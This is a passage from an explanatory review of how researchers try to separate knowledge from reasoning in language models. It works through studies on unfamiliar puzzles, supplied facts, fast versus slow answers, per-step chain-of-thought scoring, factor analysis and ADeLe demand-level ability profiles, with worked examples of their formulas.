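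Claire Stevenson and colleagues gave such puzzles to children aged 7 to 9, adults and four AI models, using the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a set of symbols. The University of Amsterdam reports that children averaged 67% and did even better with the symbols, while the models sometimes scored below 20% on the symbols. The researchers conclude that the models recognise patterns in familiar situations but lack the abstract idea of an ordered sequence.

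Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) had answered a similar criticism based on tests with scrambled alphabets. They argued that those puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the puzzles about as well as people did. The code could do the counting, but the model still had to find the rule and write a program that applied it. This result suggests that at least some of the failures came from counting, though it does not explain why children can manage without a computer. Newer models may do better on both parts of the task.

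Another method works on almost any multiple-choice exam. The tester replaces the correct option with "none of the others", which becomes the right answer. A model that has memorised the original answer, or that picks whichever option best matches the question, can no longer select that answer. Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) reported that every model they tested lost accuracy.

Knowledge still helps on the altered question. Someone who knows that the right answer is "appeal to ignorance" can see that it is missing and choose "none of the others" without further reasoning. The change also makes the question harder for an unsure solver. Suppose a solver can recognise each wrong option 90% of the time, independently of the rest. It would then reject all three wrong options only 0.9^3, or 73%, of the time. In the original question, the solver only had to find the correct option more convincing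 than the others. Part of the drop would therefore occur even in a solver who had never seen the exam.

### Separating novelty from difficulty

Puzzles with coloured grids have a similar problem. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*, generated many versions of each puzzle with the same hidden rule, such as moving a shape by anything from 1 to 30 squares. They argue that only a model that keeps succeeding as the versions get more complex has mastered the rule. But moving a shape 30 squares takes a large grid, and models can have trouble with the grid itself. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, found that GPT-4o solved more puzzles when the grids were smaller. Its success rate rose from 13% to 28% on puzzles about moving a shape and from 15% to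 34% on puzzles about copying one. The rules had not changed, so the improvement must have come from the smaller grids.

People also do worse in unfamiliar situations, as chess masters do when they try to remember random boards. A drop alone is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot reason. It would be more informative to give people and models both versions of a task and compare the drops:

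D = (M_familiar − M_unfamiliar) − (H_familiar − H_unfamiliar)

M stands for the model's scores and H for people's. If a model falls from 90% to 50% and people fall from 80% to 60%, D is 20 points. D cancels out difficulty that affects both equally, but not difficulty peculiar to models, such as reading a grid as rows of numbers. The letter-puzzle study is valuable because it has all four scores, and the children's did not fall when the symbols replaced letters. Pleiss and colleagues have no human scores for their chess positions, but they cite an experiment in which experts and novices made errors less than 1% of the time when judging checks, even with an unfamiliar notation for the pieces. However, that experiment changed how the pieces looked, and its task was much simpler than choosing a move.

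The researchers in most of these studies also had to guess what was unfamiliar to the models, because developers rarely disclose their training data. Pleiss and colleagues argue that misclassified positions would make the measured drop too small, because a model should play better in supposedly unfamiliar positions that it had seen and worse in supposedly familiar ones that it hadn't. This argument is reasonable for individual positions, since a random board with 20 pieces is very unlikely to appear in any text. It is less reassuring for whole types of task, as Gemini's knowledge of the ARC colours shows. Researchers who train their own models, for instance only on old text, can check what those models have seen.

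## Tests that supply the facts or limit the thinking

Invented worlds and random chess positions test reasoning by making what a model has memorized useless. Researchers can also keep the questions the same and change the conditions for answering them. They can put the necessary facts in the prompt or limit how long the model may think before answering. Supplying the facts should raise the score if the model lacked knowledge, and allowing more thinking should raise it if the model lacked steps of reasoning.

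### Four scores instead of one

Combining the two changes gives four scores. Suppose a model does as follows on an invented test.

| | Answers at once | Thinks first |
|---|---|---|
| No facts supplied | 40% | 55% |
| Facts supplied | 60% | 85% |

Supplying the facts raises the score by 20 points if the model answers at once and by 30 if it thinks first. Thinking raises the score by 15 points without the facts and by 25 with them. So if the facts are added first, they account for 20 of the total 45 points and thinking for 25, but if thinking is added first, the facts account for 30 and thinking for 15.

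Averaging over the two orders credits 25 points to facts and 20 to thinking. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a team's earnings among its members. It is a fair rule for sharing, but it does not uncover a true split. If facts and thinking helped independently, the model would score 40 + 20 + 15 = 75% with both. The remaining 10 points are the interaction:

I = both − facts only − thinking only + neither = 85 − 60 − 55 + 40 = 10

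The model earns these 10 points only when it has both the facts and room to reason, for instance on a chemistry question that needs a constant it has forgotten and a calculation too long to do in one step. There is no more reason to credit the points to one than to the other, and the average's split of 5 points each is a convention.

The size of the interaction depends on how we measure improvement. Supplying the facts multiplies the score by 1.5 if the model answers at once and by about 1.55 if it thinks first, so there is almost no interaction when we measure improvement as a ratio. This roughly matches the earlier formula P = f^m × s^n, in which supplying the facts multiplies the score by the same factor however well the model reasons.

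The separate numbers are more useful than any split. The 30 is the relevant number when deciding whether to give a search engine to a model that already thinks before answering, and the 25 when deciding whether to pay for longer thinking in a model that already has the facts.

### Supplying the facts for science questions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a very similar experiment in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, using a method they call KRUX. They had DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, work through science questions. They then extracted the general facts from its chain of thought, rewrote them as standalone statements and added them to the prompts of two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

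They compared each small model with a version they had trained on about 462,000 of R1's answers to mathematics problems, instead of limiting thinking time. This training taught the model to reason at length without teaching it much science. For the scores without R1's help, each model received facts from its own chain of thought, so that all the prompts looked alike. The table gives results on GPQA and on the mainly scientific part of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

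| Test and model | Own facts | R1's facts | Maths training, own facts | Maths training, R1's facts | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen | 34.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 53.5 | +1.1 |
| GPQA, Llama | 29.1 | 43.6 | 36.2 | 53.8 | +3.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 74.0 | −2.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama | 47.7 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 69.0 | −3.4 |

On GPQA, supplying R1's facts added 13 to 18 points and the training added 5 to 10. On MMLU-Pro, the facts helped less after training, so the two partly substituted for each other. The interactions between facts and training are small compared with the main effects, and their sign depends on the test.

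The small models may never have learned R1's facts, or may have learned them but failed to recall them. To find out which was more likely, Li and colleagues turned the facts that the maths-trained models had used into quiz questions. On the MMLU-Pro facts, the original Qwen answered 82.5% of the questions correctly and the maths-trained version 81.5%, so the training had not added this knowledge. Yet the original Qwen's exam score rose from 59.0% to 63.7% when its prompt contained the maths-trained version's facts instead of its own. It could recognise most of these facts but had not recalled them when needed. Li and colleagues conclude that recalling relevant knowledge is a major bottleneck in scientific reasoning, and that training a model to reason improves its recall. However, the quiz was multiple-choice, and recognising a fact among several options is easier than recalling it.

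#### When a fact is also a hint

R1's facts came from its attempt to solve the question, so R1 had already selected which facts to use. That selection can be the hard part, as it was for the physics students who sorted problems by their surface features. Li and colleagues acknowledge that supplying the right facts may make a problem easier by narrowing the search, even for a model that had already learned them.

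In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a GPQA question asks which of four structures plays no part in a certain gene therapy. R1's list describes one of the four as not directly involved in the relevant process and another as unrelated to it, so a model that reads the list has only two options left. Li and colleagues nevertheless found no leaked answers when they checked the facts from 300 chains of thought by hand.

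They also ran two experiments to rule out hints, but neither is decisive. In the first, giving a model the facts from its own chain of thought hardly changed its score, which they took as a sign that the lists do not contain answers. But a list containing the model's own answer would not change its score either, because the model would have given that answer anyway. In the second, they mixed each question's facts with facts from five other questions in the same subject. The gain on MMLU-Pro fell from 9.8 to 5.9 points for Qwen and from 12.8 to 10.4 for Llama. Any hints were still in the mixture, so the remaining gain could come from them. Facts chosen by someone who had not tried to solve the question would make a cleaner test. Some of the benefit of R1's facts probably comes from R1's reasoning.

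### Fast and slow answers

Limiting the thinking is easier, because nobody has to decide which facts to supply. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, gave 15 models the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, under two conditions. In the fast condition, the model had to reply with a single letter and no explanation. In the slow condition, it wrote out a long chain of thought first. Yang and colleagues treat fast accuracy as a measure of knowledge, and the gain from slow thinking as a measure of reasoning:

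gain = A_slow − A_fast = (1 − A_fast) × r_c − A_fast × r_o

The gain from slow thinking is (1 − A) × r_c − A × r_o, where A is the accuracy of fast answers, r_c is the share of wrong fast answers that slow thinking corrects, and r_o is the share of right fast answers that it spoils, called overthinking. A version of Qwen with 7 billion weights got 67.8% of its fast answers right. Slow thinking corrected 36.5% of its wrong answers and spoiled 11.4% of its right ones, so the gain was 0.322 × 36.5 − 0.678 × 11.4, or about 4 percentage points.

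| Model (billions of weights) | Fast | Slow | Gain | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (1.5) | 53.9% | 50.0% | −3.9 | 29.9% | 32.8% |
| Qwen (7) | 67.8% | 71.8% | 4.0 | 36.5% | 11.4% |
| Qwen (32) | 79.5% | 81.1% | 1.5 | 33.9% | 6.8% |
| LLaMA (8) | 60.3% | 65.7% | 5.4 | 40.0% | 17.3% |
| LLaMA (70) | 81.1% | 82.4% | 1.3 | 38.1% | 7.2% |
| QwQ (32) | 77.7% | 85.6% | 7.9 | 54.6% | 5.5% |

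The smallest Qwen did worse when it thought. It corrected 29.9% of its mistakes, which is hardly evidence of reasoning, since picking again at random from four options would correct 25%. QwQ, which its developers trained to reason, is the most informative case. It was about as accurate as the 32-billion-weight Qwen when answering fast, but corrected far more of its mistakes when answering slowly. The design can therefore detect a difference in reasoning between two models that seem to have about the same amount of knowledge.

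The gain also varied by subject. Averaged over the 15 models, it was 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, but close to zero in biology and medicine, −1.4 in history and −3.0 in political science. Yang and colleagues suggest that thinking cannot make up for missing facts and gives a model more chances to go wrong.

Their conclusion about size is weaker. Between the smallest and largest Qwen, fast accuracy rose by 25.6 points and the gain from thinking by only 5.4, so they conclude that size improves knowledge more than reasoning. But the gain is small at large sizes partly because a model that is usually right when fast has few mistakes left to correct. With thinking, the largest Qwen corrected 33.9% of its fast mistakes and spoiled 6.8% of its right answers. If it had kept those rates but started from the 7-billion-parameter model's fast accuracy of 67.8%, its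 gain would have been 0.322 × 33.9 − 0.678 × 6.8, or 6.3 points, instead of 1.5. That is more than the smaller model's 4.0, though the rates might change with a different set of mistakes.

#### What a fast answer can hide

A model can also reason when it answers fast. As the Dallas example showed, it can combine two facts within a single forward pass, and larger models usually have more layers in which to do so. Fast answers could therefore become more accurate with model size partly because this hidden reasoning improves.

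Yang and colleagues give an example of a fast answer to a question about how many ways there are to assign 20 courses to 10 professors, two each. The model replied with the letter of the correct option, 20!/2^10. It may have remembered the formula, worked it out internally, eliminated the other options or guessed, but their method would count all of these as knowledge.

*Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models with a setting that turns thinking on or off can keep thinking when told not to. Researchers who use fast answers therefore need to check that the model wrote nothing before its answer.

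Another option is to compare short thinking with long thinking. Li and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini at low and high reasoning settings on 15,567 science questions and kept the 1,260 that at least one of the models got wrong at the low setting and right at the high one. They examined a sample of 80 and attributed 90% of the failures to too little reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Some questions must have entered the set by luck, since a model can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. But GPT-5, which was not used to select the questions, also gained more from its high setting on the selected questions (12.2 points) than on all the questions (3.0 points). About 93% of the selected questions involve numbers, so the set mostly tests quantitative reasoning.

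### Thinking also helps models remember

The fast-and-slow method counts everything that thinking adds as reasoning, but some of that gain is better recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, in two wordings and in both directions.

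By these standards GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% to 34%. With thinking, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. Models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they did not seem to have stored. This difference suggests that thinking helped mainly by improving recall rather than by letting models work out or guess the answers, though a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

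Other results also show that thinking helps models find stored facts, though by varying amounts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares 30 models with thinking on and off and reports an average improvement of 2.3 points on factual questions. The improvement was largest on moderately hard questions and disappeared on the most obscure ones, as one would expect if the models had never stored those facts. Several models did worse with thinking on, largely because they more often declined to answer.

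These findings seem to conflict with the losses in history and political science. This may be partly because MMLU lists the right answer among the options, so a model only has to recognise it and has less need of thinking to help it recall facts. Calderon and colleagues found that reversing a question made it harder for nearly all the models to answer unaided, but no harder in multiple-choice form. The effect of thinking also depends on the model. QwQ gained from it in 12 of 13 subject areas, including history.

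Even when a model reasons before answering, it may not recall everything it can. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) told four reasoning models to think step by step. The instruction slightly improved their answers to trivia questions, by just over one point for an open-weight OpenAI model, but did not help them with mathematics. Ma and Hewitt suggest that developers have trained these models to reason well about mathematics but not to search their memories as thoroughly.

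### Scoring each written step

Another approach is to look for knowledge and reasoning in the chain of thought itself. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, used GPT-4o to divide models' answers to medical and mathematical questions into steps. For the medical questions, GPT-4o also identified the medical claim in each step and compared it with passages from textbooks. The Knowledge Index is the share of the t steps that agree with the textbooks:

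KI = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_t) / t

where c_i is 1 if step i agrees and 0 if it does not.

Their measure of reasoning, Information Gain, asks how much each step helps a reader to predict the right answer. The reader is another language model. After each step, Wu, Liu and colleagues calculate the probability P that it gives to the correct answer and convert this to perplexity, a measure of surprise. For an answer of one token, perplexity is 1/P, so a probability of 25% gives a perplexity of 4. Information Gain is the average fall in perplexity per step:

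ΔI = [(PPL_0 − PPL_1) + (PPL_1 − PPL_2) + … + (PPL_(t−1) − PPL_t)] / t

The researchers used these measures to compare supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. They trained one 7-billion-weight Qwen model on medicine and a related one on mathematics.

| Training | Knowledge Index, medicine | Information Gain, medicine | Information Gain, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics |
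|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 40.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.4 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 51.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 61.7% |

Wu, Liu and colleagues conclude that imitating worked answers adds knowledge at the expense of reasoning, while reinforcement learning improves both. The formula for Information Gain suggests another explanation for the loss. Every intermediate perplexity appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel:

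ΔI = (PPL_0 − PPL_t) / t

The average depends only on the reader's starting perplexity, its final perplexity and the number of steps. A chain of thought that lowers perplexity from 4 to 1.5 scores 0.5 if it takes five steps and 0.25 if it takes ten, even if every step is sound. Wu, Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning added redundant steps, so the scores may have fallen because the models became wordier, with no loss in their ability to reach an answer.

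The Knowledge Index is not a pure measure of knowledge either. Reinforcement learning raised it by more than 10 points, although this kind of training adds few new facts. In one case, about a patient who had lost hearing after chemotherapy, the fine-tuned model chose the wrong drug and misdescribed how it works, while a version with additional reinforcement learning chose the right one. Wu, Liu and colleagues believe the second model had learned to avoid lines of thought that contained errors. If they are right, the index partly reflects good judgement about which facts to use.

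On four of five medical tests, accuracy correlated more strongly with the Knowledge Index than with Information Gain. The researchers take this as evidence that medicine depends more on knowledge, but the evidence is weak because they compared only a few versions of two small models. They could not calculate a Knowledge Index for mathematics because they had no reference collection for it.

#### Knowledge precision and recall

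A model can score well on the Knowledge Index by writing a few safe statements, even if it leaves out something essential. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, also measure omissions. They had four language models list the knowledge needed for each MMLU question and merged the lists into a reference collection of about 112,000 items. Precision is the share of the knowledge in a model's chain of thought that is correct. Recall is the share of the question's reference items that appear in the chain of thought. For example, if a model uses five pieces of knowledge, and four are correct and match items on a reference list of eight, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%.

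Across 13 models, precision ranged from 86% to 98% and recall from 67% to 92%, so the models differed more in what they left out than in what they got wrong. Hwang and colleagues then had Llama 3 retry questions on which it had misapplied some knowledge. It answered 66.2% of these questions correctly when the prompt included the misapplied and missing knowledge.

Much of this improvement may come from being told the method. For a question about how fast the water level falls in a leaking cone, the list includes the chain rule from calculus and the exact equation to use it in. A student given that list would have little left to do but arithmetic. One item is also wrong, because it treats the water's radius as fixed while the level falls. A student who relied on it would conclude that the level falls three times as fast as it really does.

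Low recall does not necessarily mean that a model lacks knowledge. Hwang and colleagues trained Llama 3 to prefer correct chains of thought that used fewer of the reference items. Its recall fell from 82.0% to 74.4%, but accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.6%. The model may not have needed the missing items, or it may have used them without writing them down.

All these scores depend on the text showing how the model reached its answer, which it apparently did not do in one example from Gekhman and colleagues. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 with thinking off, which was wrong, and 2018 with thinking on, which was right. Its chain of thought only restated the question and planned a web search that the model could not carry out. When they replaced this text with their repeated "Let me think.", the model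 still answered 2018, but a single copy was not enough. A step-by-step scorer would have found no useful knowledge or reasoning in the chain of thought, although the model needed the processing time that writing it provided.

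## Scoring knowledge and reasoning on separate scales

A chain of thought is an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer, so some researchers look only at which questions models get right. If models that did well on one factual test also did well on others, while their scores on reasoning puzzles varied independently, that would suggest that knowledge and reasoning are distinct abilities.

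### Factor analysis of language models

Researchers can look for such patterns with factor analysis, as psychologists do with people. The simplest version assumes that each model has a single general ability, g, which affects its score on every test:

score on test i = λi × g + a part specific to test i

The scores and g are measured in standard deviations from the average. The loading λi measures how strongly test i depends on g. If two tests have only g in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. When a group of tests correlates more strongly than their loadings predict, researchers add another factor that affects only that group.

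Ilić and Gignac took their scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-copies, which left 591. Scores on the 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73 with each other, well above the figure for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

They had also expected four narrower factors, for fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. An analysis with all four gave impossible results, including negative variances. The version that fitted the data had only one narrower factor, which combined reading with subject knowledge, and no separate factor for reasoning.

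This is weak evidence that models lack a separate reasoning ability, because the tests may not have measured one. Ilić and Gignac counted HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, as a test of fluid reasoning. But its scores correlated at 0.95 with a reading test and at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two fluid reasoning tests, both mathematical. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the three tests were acceptable at best, and that none used puzzles with shapes, such as Raven's matrices.

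They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, for several reasons. Gignac defines intelligence as the capacity to complete new tasks, and it is hard to be sure that a test is new to a model trained on so much text. Models also often fail to apply what they have learned to new situations, and make some mistakes that even people of low ability would avoid. A model with more and better training might do well on all 12 tests, much as a well-taught student gets good marks in every subject, and this would produce the same correlations as differences in intelligence would.

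### Why new models change the factors

Scores on two tests can correlate perfectly across models even if the tests require different abilities. Suppose four models differ only in size, and the larger ones do better on both tests. They score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a test of facts, and 30, 50, 70 and 90 on a test of reasoning. The correlation is 1, so factor analysis finds a single factor. Then a developer releases a small model trained heavily on reasoning, and it scores 20 on facts and 90 on reasoning. Across all five models the correlation falls to 0.47. The analysis may now find two factors, although the first four models have not changed.

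Studies of real models disagree in a similar way. The ADeLe Team, whose rival method is described below, point out that a 2023 study found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one a few months later. Epoch AI later found two. The ADeLe Team attribute the disagreement to changes in the models and narrow selections of tests. The studies differed in both, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

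Factor analysis also misses any ability that nearly all the models have or nearly all lack, as it does with people. New language models can make an analysis out of date within months, whereas human abilities change little from one decade to the next.

### Rating the questions

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by rating the questions instead of comparing the models. *Nature* published a revised version under the same title in 2026. The method, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), scores each model on 18 scales, and a model's scores do not change when other models are added.

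The researchers began by writing a rubric, or scoring guide, for each scale. The project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists the rubrics.

| Kind of demand | Scales |
|---|---|
| Thinking and language (11) | Attention; understanding language; expressing ideas; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
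| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences; formal sciences, such as mathematics; social sciences and humanities; applied sciences, such as medicine and law; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | How unusual the question is; how long a competent person would need |

Each scale runs from 0, for a question that does not require the ability, to 5 or above. The rubrics describe every level and give three examples of each. On the scales for academic knowledge, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, level 3 to high school and level 5 to graduate study. A puzzle that starts "if all A are B, some B are C" might score 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

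GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions on all 18 scales. The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues needed questions whose difficulty came mainly from that ability. Hardly any question requires only one ability, so they accepted questions that required others at the same level or lower. For example, a question counts towards a model's natural-science score at level 3 if it is at level 3 for natural science and no higher than 3 on any other scale. They call the natural-science demand in such a question dominant.

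Finally, they calculated how often the model succeeded at each level and fitted a curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(k(l − a)))

Here P is the chance of success, l is the question's level, and k is how steeply success falls as questions get harder. The model's ability, a, is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on the 3,785 questions that counted towards that scale.

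An ability score, unlike an average, doesn't depend on how many questions there are at each level. Llama got 62% of those 3,785 questions right. Zhou and colleagues point out that if someone made 500 copies of each level 5 question, Llama's average would fall below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same.

In practice, the reported score is the area under the curve, which equals ln(1 + e^(ka)) / k. This is almost the same as a, the level at which the model succeeds half the time, if the model nearly always succeeds at level 0. But some early models often fail even the easiest questions. If a is 1 and k is 0.5, the model succeeds only 62% of the time at level 0, and the area is 1.95. The weakest models' reported scores can therefore be well above a.

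The ratings also show how thoroughly existing tests mix knowledge with reasoning. A Chinese civil service exam that developers use to test logical reasoning makes considerable demands on nearly every scale. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the makers of 14 benchmarks claimed to test with the abilities that the ratings showed were tested. For nine of the benchmarks, the two lists had no ability in common.

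### From a profile to a prediction

A model's scores on all the scales make up its ability profile. Comparing this profile with a question's demands can explain why the model is likely to fail. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2), and a question demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that the model will fail because its second ability is 2 and the question requires 4. Raising the third ability would not help because it is already well above the required level.

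This prediction assumes that strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. Applying the function σ from the quizbowl model to each gap between ability and demand gives chances of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. If the model needs all four abilities and they are independent, its chance of success is the product, about 7%. If we instead average the four chances, we get 67% and would predict success. Zhou and colleagues tried several averages on the real data, and the most accurate gave low values more weight than an ordinary average does.

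Training a separate program for each of the 15 language models gave better predictions. Each program received a question's 18 levels and the chance that a random guess would be wrong, then estimated how likely its model was to answer correctly. Accuracy was measured as how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1. The table compares the results with those of a Llama model trained to predict success from the question's text, and with predictions based on a single difficulty rating from 1 to 5.

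| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Trained Llama | One difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The demand levels predicted success on unfamiliar tests better than the text of the questions did, which is good evidence that they capture something general. But on whole new benchmarks they were only 0.05 better than GPT-4o's single rating of each question's difficulty, and for two of the reasoning models the single rating did slightly better. Most of the predictive power on new benchmarks therefore seems to come from overall difficulty, with rather little added by distinguishing kinds of difficulty.

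Zhou and colleagues also found that a program using only six of its 19 inputs scored 0.74 on new benchmarks, almost as high as with all 19. The six included logical reasoning and knowledge of formal sciences, but none of the other knowledge scales. They warn against dropping the rest because the most important scales vary between model families.

### Size and chain of thought

The 15 models were OpenAI models, Meta's Llama models, and small Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the worked answers of its reasoning model R1. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Scores for logical and quantitative reasoning, for learning and abstraction, and for identifying relevant information were higher in models trained to write a chain of thought, including some small ones.

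Overall scores don't show this difference. The Qwen model with 32 billion weights got 75% of all the questions right, and the Llama model with 405 billion got 68%. The profiles suggest that the smaller model scored higher because it reasoned better, despite having less knowledge.

Scores for understanding other minds also rose with chain of thought, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that such questions often require a model to separate the facts of a situation from what each person believes. But only about 300 questions counted towards this scale.

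Ilić and Gignac's results are compatible with the finding about size, although they seem to conflict with it. In their sample, the number of weights correlated at 0.54 with the general factor but only 0.11 with the factor for reading and subject knowledge. That second factor contains only the variation that the general factor leaves unexplained. If larger models know more and also do better on the other tests, the general factor absorbs most of the effect of size on knowledge.

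In both the Llama and Qwen families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second largest on nearly every scale. Ability scores have no upper limit, so this is better evidence that size brings diminishing returns than a plateau in average scores, which can level off simply because they cannot exceed 100%. But finished models can differ in their training as well as their size, so training experiments that change one thing at a time give stronger evidence about causes.

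The ADeLe Team conclude that AI can reason only up to a certain level of difficulty, and that the useful question is where that limit lies for each model. A model may pass one reasoning test and fail another because the questions differ in difficulty.

### How separate the scales are

Questions that are hard in one way tend to be hard in others. Ratings for learning and abstraction correlated above 0.8 with two other scales, and strongly with logical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues reply that even when two scales correlate at 0.8, a question can rate high on one and zero on the other. The scales are therefore distinct in principle, but such questions are rare in this collection, so many scores are based on overlapping sets of questions. For example, a question at level 4 on both logical reasoning and natural science counts equally towards both scores.

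The rule for choosing questions can also lower the score for the wrong ability. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, by the research group General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives an example. A question requires level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, and a model's true levels are 6 and 1. The model will probably fail because it does not know enough natural science, but the failure lowers its formal-science score and does not count towards its natural-science score. If the question tested logical reasoning instead of formal sciences, the same gap in knowledge would lower the model's reasoning score.

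The opposite error can also occur when a model remembers an answer that the rubric assumes it has to work out. The Policy Lab imagines a question about the distance between two obscure villages, with documents from which a reader could calculate it. The question would be rated high for attention and quantitative reasoning, but a model that already knew the distance could answer without using the documents, and its success would still raise its reasoning scores.

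A high score for logical reasoning can still reflect practice on similar problems, because the scale for unusual questions does little to control for familiarity, although it is meant to. Under the rule, a logic question at level 4 counts only if its unusualness is rated 4 or lower, which excludes the most unusual questions and keeps all the familiar ones. The annotator also has to estimate how common a question is without seeing the tested model's training data.

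#### A language model as annotator

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of questions and then reached a consensus. GPT-4o's average agreement with the consensus was 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 usually counts as good. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.83, and its ratings predicted the models' results almost as well, so the method does not depend on one company's model.

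GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, which could be a problem if it misjudged the questions it got wrong. Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation on average (−0.06) between its disagreements with people and its wrong answers, though the correlation on individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38.

The agreement shows that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as people do, but it cannot show that people and models need the same abilities to answer a question. The predictions are better evidence of that, because they would have failed if the ratings were unrelated to how difficult the questions are for models.

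### Hard questions and newer models

The collection has few very hard questions. According to the ADeLe Team's charts, 337 questions at level 5 count towards logical reasoning, but only 23 count towards identifying relevant information. No question is rated above 5, so if a model succeeds more than half the time at level 5, Zhou and colleagues have to extend the curve beyond the data. They assume that every model's success rate falls to zero by level 20 and give that assumed point half the weight in fitting the curve.

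Scores above 5 are therefore very sensitive to small changes in the success rate. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right at level 3 and 80% at level 5. Ignoring the assumed zero, a curve through these points reaches 50% at level 8.4. If the model got 75% right at level 5 instead, the curve would reach 50% at level 7.0. With only 23 questions, one extra mistake lowers the success rate by about 4 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues give less weight to levels with fewer than 100 questions, but this makes the score depend more on easier questions and the assumed zero.

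The best of the original 15 models, OpenAI's o1, already got 84% of the questions right. The ADeLe Team acknowledge that much more powerful models have appeared since they released the first version in March 2025. A current model would probably get most of the remaining questions right too, which would make it hard to tell from the collection which of the model's abilities were strongest.

The Policy Lab compared the profiles of 21 models by release date. At least one model had passed level 5 on every group of scales. The best scores rose roughly in a straight line over time on every group except attention, with no sign of levelling off. On the scale for how long a task takes, each level above the lowest ones represents about ten times as much human working time, so a straight line on that scale means exponential growth in task length.

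These trends are reasonable evidence that models have improved at both knowledge and reasoning. They are weaker evidence about which is improving faster, because the highest scores are extrapolated and the same level may not be equally hard to reach on each scale. The comparison also leaves out Anthropic's Claude models and tool use, which could supply missing facts.

Some other profiles do not depend on a fixed set of questions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published scales of AI abilities in June 2025, and experts use their judgement to assign the levels. This makes it easier to cover new models, but the levels cannot predict success on a particular question because they do not come directly from test results.

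Zhou and colleagues propose extending their scales by keeping the present rubrics and adding a second set, from 5 to 10, for questions that now rate 5 or above. They suggest that some of the new questions be less adversarial versions of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The existing levels would keep their meaning, so researchers could still compare new models with old ones.

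## Changing the training data and examining the weights

The ability profiles in the last section describe finished models, which differ in size, training text and many other ways. Researchers who train their own models can change one of these factors and hold the rest fixed. If they have a model's weights, they can also delete some of them and see which abilities get worse. Both kinds of experiment help test the objection that a model's reasoning is only a set of stored procedures.

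### A model trained on text from before 1931

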